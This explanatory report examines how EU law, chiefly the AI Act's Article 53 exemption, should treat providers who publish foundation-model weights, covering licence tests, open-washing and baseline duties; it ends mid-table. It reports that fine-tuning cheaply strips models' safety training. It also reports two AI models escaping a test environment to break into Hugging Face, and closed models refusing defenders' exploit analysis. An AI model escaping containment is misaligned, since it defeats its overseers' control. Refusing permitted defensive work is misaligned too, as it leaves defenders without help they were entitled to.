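# Proportionate obligations for providers of openly licensed foundation models

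## What changes when model weights are published

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions or writing software. The term in European Union law is "general-purpose AI model". Some developers keep the model on their own servers and offer access to it. Others publish the model itself, after which anyone can download, run and change it.

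Legislators in several jurisdictions have placed duties on providers, the companies or research groups that develop a model and make it available under their own name. Some of those duties make sense only if the provider can see how people use its model and can switch it off. A provider that has published its model's weights can do neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review of AI risks, records two opposite responses. One is to hold some of these models to special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release. The other is to exempt them from requirements, such as reporting, that other models must meet.

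### Weights and degrees of openness

A foundation model is a neural network, a very long chain of additions and multiplications that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that chain, and they start out more or less random. During training, the developer's software repeatedly runs huge amounts of text through the network, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The weights of the finished model contain whatever it has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026).

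Producing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying one costs almost nothing because the weights are files. Someone who has the weights and knows the architecture (how the numbers fit together) needs nothing more from the developer to run the model. They can also fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples) for a tiny fraction of the original cost.

Providers can release a model to varying degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access and describes choosing among them as a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale with seven levels. The table shows how much control each of the seven leaves to the provider.

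| Level of access | What an outsider can do | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything |
| Hosted application | Use the model through a website or app | See the use, filter it, change or withdraw the model |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | The same |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Have the provider's servers train a custom version | The same, and screen the training examples |
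| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Publish a newer version, rely on the licence |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study the training | The same |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | Publish a newer version |

Restricted weights fall in the middle of this range. Some providers give their weights only to applicants they approve. Others let anyone download them but attach conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models, which it releases without the training code. Whether such a licence counts as open in law is a separate question. Technically, a person with restricted weights has the whole model, and only an agreement restricts them from misusing it or passing the files on.

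*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, because the benefits and risks depend on which components a developer releases. This is true of the benefits. A researcher who has the weights but not the training data can observe what a model does but has to guess why. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls releasing weights without training data "open distribution" and argues that it rules out whole lines of research, such as how the training data shape a model's cultural assumptions. Control over use, however, falls sharply at one point, when outsiders can download the weights instead of only fine-tuning the model on the provider's servers. A provider that then releases its data and code gives outsiders much more to study but loses little more control, because it has already lost most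 of it.

### What a provider controls before release

Until it publishes the weights, an open provider can do nearly everything a closed one can. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sorts the technical measures that remain meaningful for open models into five stages: choosing the training data, training, evaluation, staged deployment, and tracing what happens to the model afterwards. The first four come before full release.

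The choice of training data comes first and may matter most. Models acquire most of their knowledge in the initial training run, and that knowledge is hard to remove later. A developer who filters out material on, say, dangerous biology can therefore produce a model that lacks the knowledge, rather than one that has it but withholds it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful examples from the training data was ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training.

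Filtering training data has limits. Casper and colleagues describe a procedure that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model but also removed many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, and found it ineffective. On present evidence, filtering works best when it removes an entire scientific field and worst against general tendencies such as toxic language. Nobody yet knows how well it can work in computer security, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

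Providers also control testing, and those that publish weights have reason to test differently. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, posted a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek assesses the publication of weights separately from its own web and API service, and tests every model it means to publish without the safeguards that run on its servers. DeepSeek says it does this because those safeguards are not included with the weights. By the next day the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), so its current status is unclear. The reasoning holds regardless, because a test with the filters on evaluates a system that downloaders will not receive.

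The provider also decides who sees the model first, and when. It can give outside auditors full access, or release the model to progressively larger groups and check for problems at each step. It can stop the release as long as the model runs only on its own servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that what a provider does before release matters more because release is irreversible.

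### What a provider loses afterwards

Two OpenAI models show the difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. A few months later it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads from Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, at more than 3 million a month. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to switch or changed the copies they already had.

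When a hosting site removes a model, casual users may not find another copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier for many of them. Removal does not stop a determined person, who needs only one copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

The provider also loses sight of how the model is used. A company that runs a model for its customers can check who they are, keep records of what they ask and close the accounts of those who break its rules. It can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's machine. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people use free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio to run compressed versions of open models on ordinary consumer hardware, outside any monitoring by a cloud company.

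Publishing a model's weights weakens its safeguards for two reasons. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A provider can publish these alongside the weights, but the user decides whether to run them. Other safeguards are built into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. This training mostly changes the model's behavior without removing the underlying knowledge, so further training can reverse it. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to switch safeguards off. They also hold that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the work burdensome.

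Gomes objects that closed models have this weakness too. In one experiment, researchers broke the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. The experiment shows that hosting a model does not guarantee safety. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples a customer sends, test the altered model, and shut the service down once it learns of the problem. A publisher of weights can do none of this for a copy it has never seen.

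### The case for open release, and the case against

The simplest argument for publishing model weights is that hardly anyone can afford to train a leading model, and published weights let everyone else start from a finished one. The US telecommunications agency NTIA (2024) named small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals as the beneficiaries. People have adapted open models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. For poorer countries, the argument is also political. Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the specialised chips on which large models run. Elsewhere, an institution that wants a capable model must either send its data abroad or download a model small enough to run on its own machines.

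Wider access to models increases competition. If a handful of companies control the best models, they decide who may use them and at what price. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) lists less concentrated markets first among the benefits of openness. Privacy and local control matter more to hospitals, law firms and governments, which can run an open model without showing their data to an outside company. A local model also keeps working when the network fails and answers without the delay of contacting a data centre, which Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes as decisive for vehicles and rescue drones.

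Publishing weights allows outside inspection, which is the benefit most directly related to safety. After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the frontier without asking its maker for permission. Having more people examine a model makes it more likely that someone finds a flaw, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that this is not guaranteed. Even when someone finds a flaw in published weights, it will persist in every copy whose owner does not update.

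Open models can also help defenders. Brookings describes how, in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack with closed models from Anthropic, the models refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analyzing an exploit like using one. The staff then made progress with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) presents the same break-in as a live test of the opposing argument that nobody can revoke or update published weights. The break-in is weak evidence for that argument because it involved OpenAI's own models in its own test, and nobody had downloaded them.

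The main objection to open release is misuse, and some of the harm is already happening. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. The graver fears, about weapons and large-scale hacking, rest more on forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, worries particularly about biology, because an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. If he is right, the help open models give defenders does not offset the help they give attackers. That may well be true for biology, but the same reasoning may well be wrong for software, where defenders can sometimes fix a fault within hours of finding it.

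Developers cannot reverse a mistaken decision to publish weights, which makes every one of these risks worse. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of openness, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Businesses that build on a published model also inherit its weaknesses, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that many products could fail at once because they are built on the same few base models.

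Whether the benefits of publishing weights outweigh the risks depends heavily on what the model can do. A model too weak to be dangerous poses little risk to weigh against the benefits, but it is harder to assume open models are that weak now that the leading ones trail the best closed models by months. Still, the disagreement is narrower than it sounds, and is about which duties to impose and how heavy they should be. Amodei writes that Anthropic has not asked for a ban on open weights and wants safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the American government to pay for open models, but also expects them to need their own safety rules because users can change the weights and developers cannot recall them.

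### Three questions about any duty

Lawyers in Europe have a standard method for disputes of this kind, the principle of proportionality. It grew up in the case law of the European Court of Justice, and Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) now makes it binding on the Union's use of its powers. The definition in ACA-Europe's *Proportionality*, a glossary entry from an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, has three parts. In plain words:

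1. Does the duty serve its aim?
2. Would a lighter duty achieve the same?
3. Is the benefit worth the harm that the duty causes?

A duty has to pass all three. One that does nothing for its aim fails at once, however cheap it is.

Courts have relied mostly on the second question. *Principle of Proportionality* (Remien, 2012) describes many cases in which judges struck down a prohibition because a duty to inform would have been enough. In the dispute over Germany's beer purity law, for instance, a label listing the ingredients could have protected drinkers as well as a rule about what could be sold as beer. Judges have also been wary of requiring businesses to get permission before they act, and accept such requirements only where a later check would come too late to be effective. That seems clearly true of published weights, at least where the possible harm is severe, so the general preference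 for checking afterwards counts for less here than it does for beer.

Remien finds that courts apply the test much more strictly to national governments than to the Union's own legislature, whose measures they have sometimes upheld unless "manifestly inappropriate". Remien also finds that the third question plays only a marginal role. A duty can therefore survive in court even if its burdens outweigh its benefits, so anyone designing a rule has reason to apply all three questions strictly, even where courts do not.

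### A duty to monitor users

Suppose a legislature requires every provider of a foundation model to watch for users who try to build weapons or break into computers, and to end their access.

This rule is reasonable for a hosted service. Requests pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can detect some of the dangerous ones and close the accounts that sent them. A lighter duty, such as publishing a list of forbidden uses, would stop few people who meant harm. Complying with the rule costs money and somewhat reduces users' privacy, but many providers of frontier models already accept both drawbacks.

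A provider that has published its weights would be subject to the same wording, but it has no accounts to close and no requests to read. It could build a reporting function into the software it releases with the model, but anyone can delete that, and the people with the strongest reason to do so are the ones the legislature wants to catch. Honest users would remain under surveillance, including those who chose a local model to keep their data private. The duty therefore fails the first question and brings almost no benefit in return for the burden it imposes.

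The provider can comply only by not publishing the weights, so the monitoring duty, read strictly, is a ban on open weights, even if it isn't called one. A ban might be justified for some models, but a legislature that wants one should defend it as a ban, explain why it is better than lighter measures such as filtering the training data or testing before release, and take into account the lost research, competition and privacy. Stanford HAI made the general point in 2023 that rules can burden open and closed developers very unequally even when they draw no distinction between them. Its example was liability for whatever people generate with a model or its modified versions, which falls hardest on developers whose models anyone can modify.

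An open provider's loss of control does not excuse it from every obligation, because it chose to give up that control and knew beforehand what it was giving up. A legislature can still pursue the aim of the monitoring duty through whoever is able to act. A company that runs an open model for customers on its own servers sees their requests and can monitor them, whether or not it developed the model. The developer can act before release by testing what the model can do with every safeguard removed, and by withholding it if the results are bad enough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies the same reasoning to the margin of safety, which has to be set differently when most later measures will be unavailable. Neither kind of rule reaches a person who runs an altered copy on a home computer. In that case, the provider can rely only on precautions that it built into the weights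 and that the person has not managed to remove.

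## Which releases count as open

A law that gives open providers lighter duties has to define who they are. Under a loose definition, a company can claim the lighter duties while giving the public very little, but a strict one leaves the full paperwork with developers whose models anyone can already download and study. Under the EU AI Act, whether a provider qualifies depends on both the model's licence and what the provider publishes.

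### The wording of Article 53(2)

Article 53 sets documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models, and its second paragraph exempts some open providers from two of them. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a "free and open-source licence" that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026. The provider must also publish the model's parameters, "including the weights", and information about its architecture and usage. Providers outside the EU who meet the same conditions need not appoint a representative there. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for any of these exemptions.

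The Act does not define a free and open-source licence, but *Recital 102*, in its explanatory preamble, says that such a licence can require users to credit the original provider and keep comparable terms when they pass the model on. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, criticises the same lack of a definition in the Act's separate exemption for AI systems (finished products, as opposed to the models inside them), and argues that it encourages companies to build "openish" systems.

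The Commission filled much of the gap for models with guidelines, which it published on 18 July 2025 according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have good reason to follow them.

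In those guidelines, the European Commission (2025) requires a licence to grant all four freedoms. Anyone interested must be able to obtain the model free of charge. The provider must not charge people for using the model or use its intellectual property rights to restrict what they do with it. People must also be free to modify the model and to distribute the original or their own version. The table shows which releases the Commission counts as open.

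| | Terms a provider can set | Terms that cost it the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Identity checks for safety, if they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country | A price for the download |
| Use | Proportionate bans on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights | Research-only or non-commercial use; an extra licence above a certain number of users; separate commercial licences for particular uses |
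| Distribution | Credit to the author; the same or comparable licence terms for later versions | A ban on passing on the model or its components |
| Payment | Optional support; premium versions with extra features or tools | Free academic use but paid commercial use; compulsory support contracts; access only through the provider's own paid or advertising-funded site |
| Personal data | Processing strictly for the model's security, with no commercial gain | Any other processing of personal data as a condition of access or use |

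Safety terms are the hardest part of the definition to apply. In its guidelines, the Commission says people should be able to use the model without any restrictions beyond credit and comparable distribution terms, but four paragraphs later it lets providers forbid dangerous uses. The Commission presumably intends this permission as an exception to the general rule, since it would otherwise have no effect. A provider still has to judge whether a particular ban is proportionate and rests on objective criteria. Such bans do little to stop a determined criminal, who will ignore the licence, though they may deter a company that has something to lose in court.

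The rules on payment are kinder to business than they look. A company that publishes its weights and also sells access to the same model on its own servers keeps the exemption, because the Commission objects only to a model that people can get nowhere else. This matters because hosting is an obvious way for an open developer to earn money. The rule on personal data, on the other hand, could catch an ordinary sign-up form. A provider can ask downloaders who they are in order to keep the model secure. If its sales department uses the same list, the Commission treats the form as a kind of payment. (EU product-liability law has its own test, which turns on commercial activity.)

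### What the provider must publish

The second part of the test requires a provider to publish the weights, architecture and usage information clearly enough that people can run, change and redistribute the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's kinds of input and output, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a product.

This list omits training data and training code. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the definition "minimalist" because it guarantees neither access to the data nor a practical chance of reproducing the model. Other governments have asked for more. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Singapore's framework for generative AI expects an open-source model to come with all the code, documentation and data needed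 to retrain it from scratch.

The Commission accepts that an open licence reveals little about training data, so it still requires every provider to publish a summary of that data. This seems a reasonable compromise, because if the EU used Singapore's definition, many of the best-known open-weight models would not count as open, and their makers would have less reason to care about the licence.

A less noticed gap in the test concerns safety more directly. The exemption frees providers from keeping a record of how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found, among other duties. Recital 102 justifies lighter treatment on the ground that published weights, architecture and usage information already ensure a high level of transparency. But a provider can publish all three without revealing any test results beyond a general account of the model's limitations. Outsiders can run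 their own tests on the weights, which is a real advantage over a closed model, but the weights don't show which tests the provider ran or skipped.

### Three licences put through the test

DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a short permissive licence common in ordinary software. Anyone can download the model, use it for any purpose, including a commercial one, and alter it. They can also pass it on if they keep the copyright notice, a condition the Commission allows. The licence therefore meets all four requirements and involves no payment. The same is true of the Apache licence, which also requires little more than credit.

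To count as open, a release must meet the publication condition as well as carry a permissive licence. A developer that uploads weights under the MIT licence without explaining what the model can do or how to run it does not meet that condition.

Llama 3.1 does not count as open because Meta's licence restricts its use. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes the licence's two main restrictions: companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate licence from Meta, and everyone must follow a policy that lists forbidden uses and fields. The model meets the access condition because access is free, but the user cap disqualifies it. The Commission gives such caps as an example of what a free and open-source licence cannot contain. If Meta charges for the separate licence, the model also fails the payment condition.

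If Meta deleted the cap, the list of forbidden uses would still need checking item by item. A ban on developing weapons would probably be allowed as a safety term, but a ban on a harmless line of business would not, because it has nothing to do with public safety, security or fundamental rights. Meta could bring Llama within the licence rules by removing that one clause and perhaps shortening the list.

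A cap that affects only a handful of the world's largest companies still disqualifies a provider from the whole exemption. One justification is that the Act favours open models partly because they contribute to research and economic growth, and a provider that shuts out its largest competitors contributes somewhat less. The rule may seem harsh, since everyone else can inspect the weights as freely as before, but a fixed rule is easy to apply, and a provider that fails it can still release the model if it does the paperwork. The strictness would be harder to defend if failing the test meant a ban.

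The third case is a licence that allows only research. Mistral AI has published one, which Qiu and colleagues cite as an example of commercial restrictions on open weights. A university laboratory might notice no difference between such a model and R1, because it can download the weights, fine-tune them and publish its findings, but a hospital cannot use the model on its wards. Limits to non-commercial or research use are the Commission's first example of a disqualifying restriction, so such a licence fails the test. A provider that sells commercial licences alongside the free one has also monetised the model.

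Such a provider may instead qualify for the Act's full exemption for models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", which depends on the model's purpose, whatever its licence. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, warn that this exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, so companies could present work meant for the market as science. A company already selling commercial licences for the same model would find that claim hard to maintain, but one that plans to sell them later might maintain it for a while.

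### Open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing" when a developer describes a model as open but withholds much of what people would expect an open model to include. A 2024 survey by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, cited by Nobel and colleagues, gives this complaint some support. They examined 40 text generators described as "open" or "open source" and found that, in roughly the bottom third, the developers had released the weights but little or nothing else.

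A company that calls its model open can gain a better reputation and, in the EU, possibly lighter duties. It may also strengthen its market position. Nobel and colleagues argue that Meta released Llama partly so that outside developers would build tools around Meta's design, and partly to undercut rivals that charge for access. Meta did not release its training data, and running a large model at scale still requires renting computers from a few big cloud companies.

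Yew and colleagues look for ways to exploit the exemption, as a security researcher would with software. They focus on what legal scholars call "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. A firm might withhold documentation or parts of the technology, or put the model behind a sign-up form or a restrictive licence. It might publish a model that hardly anyone can run because the hardware is too expensive. Or it might leave out the safety filters and watermarking tools that other companies would need to make sensible use of the model in Europe.

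The guidelines, which appeared a month after Yew and colleagues presented their paper in June 2025, close some of these routes. A model with a restrictive licence now clearly does not count as open, and a sign-up form is acceptable only within narrow limits. The other routes still seem to work. The Commission wants providers to explain what infrastructure a model needs, but does not require that infrastructure to be affordable. It also does not ask for safety filters or watermarking tools.

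Yew and colleagues also worry that a large company might give away a good model to put a smaller competitor out of business, a tactic that some call "AI dumping". No licence test can detect this, because the licence may be open and the public receives the model. Competition law is a better way to deal with it, because denying the exemption would only punish the release, which is the part of the company's behaviour that benefits others.

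Yew and colleagues write that there is so far little documentation of firms exploiting the Act in these ways, so it is hard to tell how often it happens. They rely on parallels from other fields, such as Japan's use of a scientific exemption to continue whaling. They cite estimates that complying with the Act can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, but a provider that qualifies as open saves only part of its compliance costs because it is exempt from only a few duties. Most of the reward for open-washing probably comes from publicity, and an exemption test can do little about that.

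### What a stricter definition does to openness

An obvious response to open-washing is to demand more openness before granting the exemption. Qiu and colleagues use game theory to find when this would work. In their game, a "generalist" company has built a general-purpose model and decides how open to make it, from 0 (no release) to 1 (every component public and no limits on use). A "specialist" company then fine-tunes the model for a particular field, which improves its performance and so increases the revenue the two companies share.

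Before they begin, a regulator announces a threshold θ, the lowest level of openness that counts as open source, and a penalty p, which the generalist bears if it stays below the threshold. "Penalty" is slightly misleading in the European case, where a closed model is legal and p is the cost of the paperwork that an exempt provider avoids.

Opening a model costs the generalist money. It can no longer charge as much for use, and it has to prepare the model and its documentation for release. It also gets something back, since its reputation improves and users now pay to run the model on their own machines. The generalist is indifferent between staying closed and meeting the threshold when

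p = θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here α₀ is the model's performance before the specialist improves it, and α₁ is its performance afterwards, which also stands for the revenue. The generalist's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, its reputational gain from a fully open model is ε per unit of performance, and the cost of running the model is c per unit of performance. The bracket is the net cost of opening the model completely, which is the revenue given up (δα₁) plus the cost of preparing the release (α₀), minus the reputation gained and the hosting costs saved. The regulator requires a fraction θ of full openness.

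If the penalty is higher than this amount, the generalist opens the model just enough to meet the threshold. If the penalty is lower, the generalist keeps the model almost completely closed and pays the penalty.

Suppose the bracket equals 1 and the penalty is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, meeting the definition costs 0.3, which is less than the penalty, so the generalist opens the model to 0.3. Raising the threshold to 0.45 raises openness to 0.45. At a threshold of 0.6, meeting the definition costs more than the penalty, and openness collapses to nearly zero. A stricter definition therefore increases openness until meeting it costs more than the penalty, when openness falls far below what the weaker definition produced. Raising the threshold further only wastes the regulator's effort. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the generalist withdraws from the market.

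The outcome also depends on the model's initial performance. In one of the paper's simulations, initial performance is low (0.1) and, without regulation, the generalist keeps the model almost closed. A moderate rule leaves both companies better off because the specialist improves the model enough to increase the revenue they divide. With a stronger model (an initial performance of 1), a stricter threshold can still increase openness and help the specialist, but it leaves the generalist worse off. A strong model earns plenty while closed, so its developer may treat the penalty as a business expense. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest scaling the penalty to features such as performance.

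This suggests that the AI Act's exemption will not persuade many leading developers to open their models. It saves them little compared with the revenue from a successful closed model, and it saves them nothing if the model poses systemic risk, because open and closed providers then have the same duties. The exemption is more likely to influence a provider that is already nearly open and only has to delete a clause from its licence to qualify.

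The model is too simple for a regulator to use in deciding where to set a threshold. It has no rival developers, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that competition or the wish to reach a recognised standard might lead companies to meet a threshold even when the penalty is tiny. It also assumes that more openness is generally good and leaves out the safety risks of release, which motivate much of the regulation. Their data show that better foundation models tend to be more closed, as predicted, but do not test what happens when a regulator changes the definition. The sudden drop in openness is still worth taking seriously, because it requires only a fixed threshold and a developer that compares costs.

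### Judging each component separately

Qiu and colleagues put openness on a single scale but concede that several dimensions might capture it better. Nobel and colleagues think the basic mistake is using a single scale or, worse, a choice between "open" and "closed". They divide an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open independently of the others.

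Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models secret but publishes their system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model before the user types anything. Mistral published the weights of Mistral 7B but refused to share details of the training data because of competition. Which company is more open depends on what someone wants to know or do.

Nobel and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should ask which component is open, how open it is, and what purpose that serves. Publishing documentation or prompts makes a system easier to oversee, while publishing the weights also gives up control over it. They fear that lawmakers who treat openness as all or nothing will consider a ban when a narrower rule would do. They also criticise the AI Act for favouring models with published weights under "vaguely defined" licences, without requiring disclosure of training data or fine-tuning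 methods. The guidelines now resolve much of the complaint about licences. The test for openness still doesn't require that disclosure, although the separate summary of training data meets part of the complaint.

A law built on this scheme faces several objections. Even with three levels of openness for each of the eight components, there would be 6,561 possible combinations. Nobel and colleagues acknowledge a "permutation problem" of this kind, and add that the components affect one another in ways that are not always predictable. They offer a research agenda and leave the rules to others. A small developer needs to know before release whether it is exempt, and each part of an eight-part test could lead to an expensive legal dispute. Some of the components, such as the supply of chips and electricity, are also largely outside a model provider's control.

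The components of a model release are not equally important for safety. A provider that publishes its prompts can change them later, but once outsiders can download the weights, it can no longer control how they are used. A law can reasonably treat openness as a yes-or-no question for duties that depend on that control.

The component approach works better for documentation. A legislature could lift each documentation duty only for providers that have already published the information the duty is meant to secure. A developer that posts its full test results would not have to keep a separate file for the authorities, while one that posts only weights and a short description would. This would close the gap in the present test, and the legal label "open" would matter less because only the published information would count. Some small developers who are now exempt would have more work, so the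 required information would have to be short enough for them to produce. Meta's user cap would no longer affect whether these duties apply, because it does not stop anyone from reading a test report.

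## Duties that apply to every open model

A provider that passes the EU's test for openness must still respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of its training data. These duties apply however weak the model is. They are a useful example of a minimal regime because they are already in force and a few small teams have tried to meet them.

The baseline duties cover even fairly small models. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion weights on a large dataset typically takes about that much computation. The threshold is only a guide, because a model below it may still count if it handles a wide range of tasks, and one above it may not count if its use is narrow.

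### Five duties and three waivers

Article 53(1) of the AI Act contains four duties, and Article 54 adds a fifth for providers outside the EU. The AI Office in the table is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Downstream providers are companies that build AI systems on someone else's model.

| Duty | What the provider has to do | Does it apply to an openly licensed model without systemic risk? | Reason |
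|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Keep a file on the model's design, training, data, test results, computing power and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request | No | An open release is already fairly transparent and supports research |
| Information for downstream providers, Article 53(1)(b) | Explain the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements to companies that build on it | No | The same |
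| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Find and respect copyright owners' opt-outs | Yes | The weights do not show how the provider obtained its data |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Complete the Commission's template and publish it | Yes | The weights reveal little about the data |
| Authorised representative, Article 54 | If based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it before release | No | An open release is already fairly transparent and supports research |

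Article 53 also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary, and the waiver does not cover that duty. An open provider must therefore respond to the AI Office's questions, although it doesn't have to keep documentation ready for them.

Closed providers can use a single document, the Model Documentation Form, for both documentation duties that open providers are exempt from. The form is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can follow to show compliance. It covers topics such as the model's design, intended uses, training process and data. It also marks which answers are for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

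The two remaining duties exist because of how developers collect data. EU copyright law lets anyone carry out text and data mining, which means copying works they can lawfully access and analysing them by computer, unless the copyright owner has reserved that right. The AI Act requires providers to identify and comply with these reservations. A photographer who suspects that a developer trained a model on her website cannot find out by downloading the model's weights.

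An open provider can perform both duties as well as a closed one, because both concern choices it makes before release. A monitoring duty is unworkable because it requires the provider to know who uses the model, but neither of these duties does. The two duties do little about dangerous uses, however. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the summary five purposes: helping copyright owners, supporting data protection, letting downstream companies judge how diverse the data are, enabling research, and making markets more competitive. Below the systemic-risk level, the EU doesn't require an open provider to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

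The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It did not change this baseline. The amendments in the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) skip Articles 51 to 55, and none changes the two annexes that list what the documentation must contain. The table therefore describes the law as of December 2026.

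Under a nearby amendment, the Commission can no longer give a code such as the Code of Practice general legal validity by a formal act, and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. Providers can still use an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, but according to the recitals, a code gives no presumption of conformity, so signing one does not by itself prove compliance.

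### From Article 28b to the present text

The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 would have placed much heavier duties on providers of open models. Article 28b applied to every provider of a foundation model, expressly including those that used free and open-source licences. Each provider would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. It would also have had to vet its data sources, write extensive documentation, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. The draft exempted open-source components from most of the Act, but excluded foundation models from that exemption.

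Article 28b of Parliament's version would have required models to maintain appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. This would have been very difficult for open providers, who cannot maintain copies they no longer control. Open-source organisations asked for lighter rules in the summer of 2023. That December, negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to divide the duties into two tiers. The 2024 Act requires risk assessment and mitigation only for models with systemic risk, and it waives most documentation duties for open models below that level.

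Parliament's draft would have required providers of generative models to publish a summary only of their use of training data protected by copyright. The final Act requires the public summary to cover all training content. This is probably easier for a small provider, which would otherwise have to decide which of its millions of documents were under copyright.

### What a small team has to produce

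Suppose a start-up in Lisbon trains a text model with 3 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and publishes it under the Apache licence. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total is 6 × 3 billion × 8 trillion, or about 1.44 × 10²³ operations. This total is just above the Commission's guide figure and far below the level at which the heavier duties begin, so the start-up has to produce a copyright policy and a training summary.

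The Act gives little detail on what a copyright policy contains, but the Code of Practice gives more. A signatory writes the policy down and makes someone responsible for it. When it collects web pages, it does not bypass paywalls, it avoids sites known for piracy, and it obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit. It takes steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works, and it gives copyright owners an address for complaints. Hosted services can forbid infringing uses in their terms. The provider of an openly licensed model can instead warn users against such uses in the model's documentation, which is sensible because it has no customers on whom to enforce terms.

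The summary follows the Commission's template, a form of about six pages. The first part identifies the provider and the model, and gives the release date and the date the provider last collected data. It also covers the languages in the data, the kinds of content and the approximate size. The size bands are very wide. For text, the start-up ticks the box for 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so competitors learn almost nothing about its training recipe.

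The second part covers each data source in turn. The last column of the table shows what the start-up would enter if it had taken 6 trillion tokens from public datasets, collected 1.5 trillion from the web and generated 0.5 trillion with another company's model.

| Source | What any provider discloses | The start-up's entry |
|---|---|---|
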